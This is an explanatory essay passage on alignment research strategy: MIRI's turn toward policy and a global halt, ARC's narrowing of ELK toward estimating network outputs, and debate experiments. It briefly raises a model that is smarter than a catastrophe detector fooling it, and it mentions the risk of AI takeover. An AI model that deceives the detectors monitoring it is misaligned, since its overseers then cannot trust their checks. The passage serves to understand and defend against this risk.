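The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and where several of the researchers behind *Corrigibility* worked, has changed course twice after slow progress. In December 2020, MIRI reported in a strategy update that it had made limited progress on the research directions it started in 2017, the ones its leaders had been most excited about. The leaders said they were shifting much of their attention to a search for more promising paths, and they still expected to find technical work worth doing.

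The second change went further, as MIRI (2024) said in its mission and strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the institute had become more pessimistic that people would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier AI development for long enough to find a realistic path forward.

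This argument depends on the deadline. MIRI mainly hoped to buy time in which someone might solve alignment, and didn't claim to have shown that it is impossible. In terms of the calculation above, it judged that few attempts would finish in time to count, and that pursuing an international halt, though unlikely to succeed, had become the better option. Someone who expects to have more time, or who thinks a halt is very unlikely, could accept everything MIRI had learned about alignment and still choose to continue.

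In December 2024 a member of the institute's communications team, answering a forum question from Roko, said it had a new technical governance team and was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before". MIRI (2024) reported in its end-of-year update that it had enough reserves for two years. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argued for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the institute seems to have kept arguing for one since.

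### ARC narrows its question

ARC restated the problem but kept its aim. In 2021 it wanted a reporter that would truthfully answer questions about anything the AI knew. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* dates the next stage to a group of posts in late 2022, when ARC began to prefer mechanistic anomaly detection, which only has to flag an output that was produced in an unusual way.

Experiments played some part in the next change. *Low probability estimation* summarises an October 2025 talk in which Jacob Hilton of ARC described tests of ways to estimate how often a small language model would produce a very rare output. His team compared methods that use the model's internals with methods that only choose inputs cleverly and observe the result. The methods that only choose inputs did better, though those using internals still beat plain random sampling. The team then moved to theory, using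 simpler networks with random weights.

By late 2025 ARC had settled on the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, it chose this goal because it is more concrete than the earlier ones and more directly connected to useful applications. Averaging a network's outputs on k random inputs gives an expected squared error of Var/k, where Var is the variance of the output. The matching sampling principle holds that every type of network has an estimator that, given a suitable short explanation for each setting of the weights, does at least this well in roughly the time it takes to run the network k times. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it reasons from the network's structure and never assumes that unseen inputs behave like those it has seen. ARC has no formal definition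 of this condition.

Reasoning from structure can be much faster than sampling. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds one time in a million, and the explanation shows that they are independent. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe once would take about 10^18.

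A simple counterexample forced ARC to repair its first statement of the principle. In the counterexample, the explanation just states the answer and the estimator copies it. In the new version, the explanation has to help with a question chosen at random, so it can't just state one prepared answer. The repair improves the statement in the way Demski hoped the game would, without requiring ARC to give up anything it wanted.

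ARC has also let its methods use more information. A network's weights might be as unreadable as an obfuscated program, in which case no method that uses only the weights could succeed in every situation. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it appears. This requires access to the training run, which developers normally have.

The narrower goal doesn't include the hardest part of ELK. ARC would use its estimates to find out how often a model does something that another AI system, a catastrophe detector, classifies as catastrophic. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, just as the person watching the SmartVault's camera could be fooled. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges this problem and mostly leaves it for later.

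### Where ARC stood in 2026

In an overview ARC published in 2026, one of its researchers wrote that work on anomaly detection was mostly set aside for now. Nobody had turned the idea into an exact conjecture, and he couldn't explain how it would work and doubted that his colleagues could. He also acknowledged that, for its current plan, ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into a better estimate, and he wrote that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

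Successes so far concern random objects. ARC has estimators that compete with sampling for several problems about random matrices and random logical formulas, and one that beats it on average for networks with random weights. *ARC's research agenda* (2026), an outside review that praises ARC for attempting a hard problem, counts the work on random networks as the one concrete result. The networks that matter for safety are trained, and they have structure that random ones lack. ARC has also started a public contest to improve its estimators for random networks. Entrants can check their error against the true average, whereas the 2022 contest depended on ARC's judgement of each counterexample.

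Christiano came back to ARC as executive director in 2026 and estimated its chances in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. ARC needs both to be true. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. His 2021 estimate of 25–50% isn't directly comparable, because it was for finding a strategy that looked as if it worked, with no deadline.

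A 10% chance is enough for him because he compares ARC's approach with the alternatives. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and that if they fail, many will fail for the same reasons. ARC's approach might still work in that case. He estimates that its work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. A rival approach with a higher chance of success may be less valuable if it mostly succeeds when other methods would have been enough anyway.

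He also thinks that if ARC's bet is wrong, there is a significant probability that the team will find out within 6–12 months. The team is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. These conditions for stopping are much clearer than ARC's general statement that it will continue with theory until it becomes more pessimistic about tractability or grows enough to branch out.

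### Stopping too late and too early

When Matolcsi left ARC, he was very sceptical that its plan would work, though he thought the research might produce a useful practical technique. An ARC colleague answered that the best case for the work didn't depend on the overall plan, because a formal way to explain neural networks would probably be useful for something. The colleague thought the priority should be to identify the exact points of disagreement and test them. Matolcsi replied that even this smaller goal required ARC to deal with empirical regularities, and the colleague later agreed that no realistic application could avoid them. Christiano's 2026 revision came after this exchange, so the criticism seems to have improved the programme as well as casting doubt on it.

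Some researchers have the opposite worry, that people abandon ideas like ELK and debate because of objections on paper, before anyone has tested them properly. They point out that a worst-case result may not rule out solutions for the useful cases. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard in general, but if the cities all lie on a circle, the shortest route follows the circle. On this view, ELK may have a solution that works for the networks people train even if it has no worst-case solution. ARC's choice of method made this kind of solution easy to miss. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor to ARC found that ELK made sense philosophically but had trouble thinking of concrete experiments to run on current models.

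The charge fits ELK at ARC better than it fits debate, which other researchers went on to test. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models argue about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges gave the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. This is good evidence that debate can help when the debaters can quote a text, but the experiment didn't test arguments whose flaw nobody can find, the problem that later led researchers to revise debate.

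Christiano has moved somewhat towards the experimenters' view. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding compared with inventing new methods. He now thinks the large majority of alignment work should build this understanding, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods such as ARC's.
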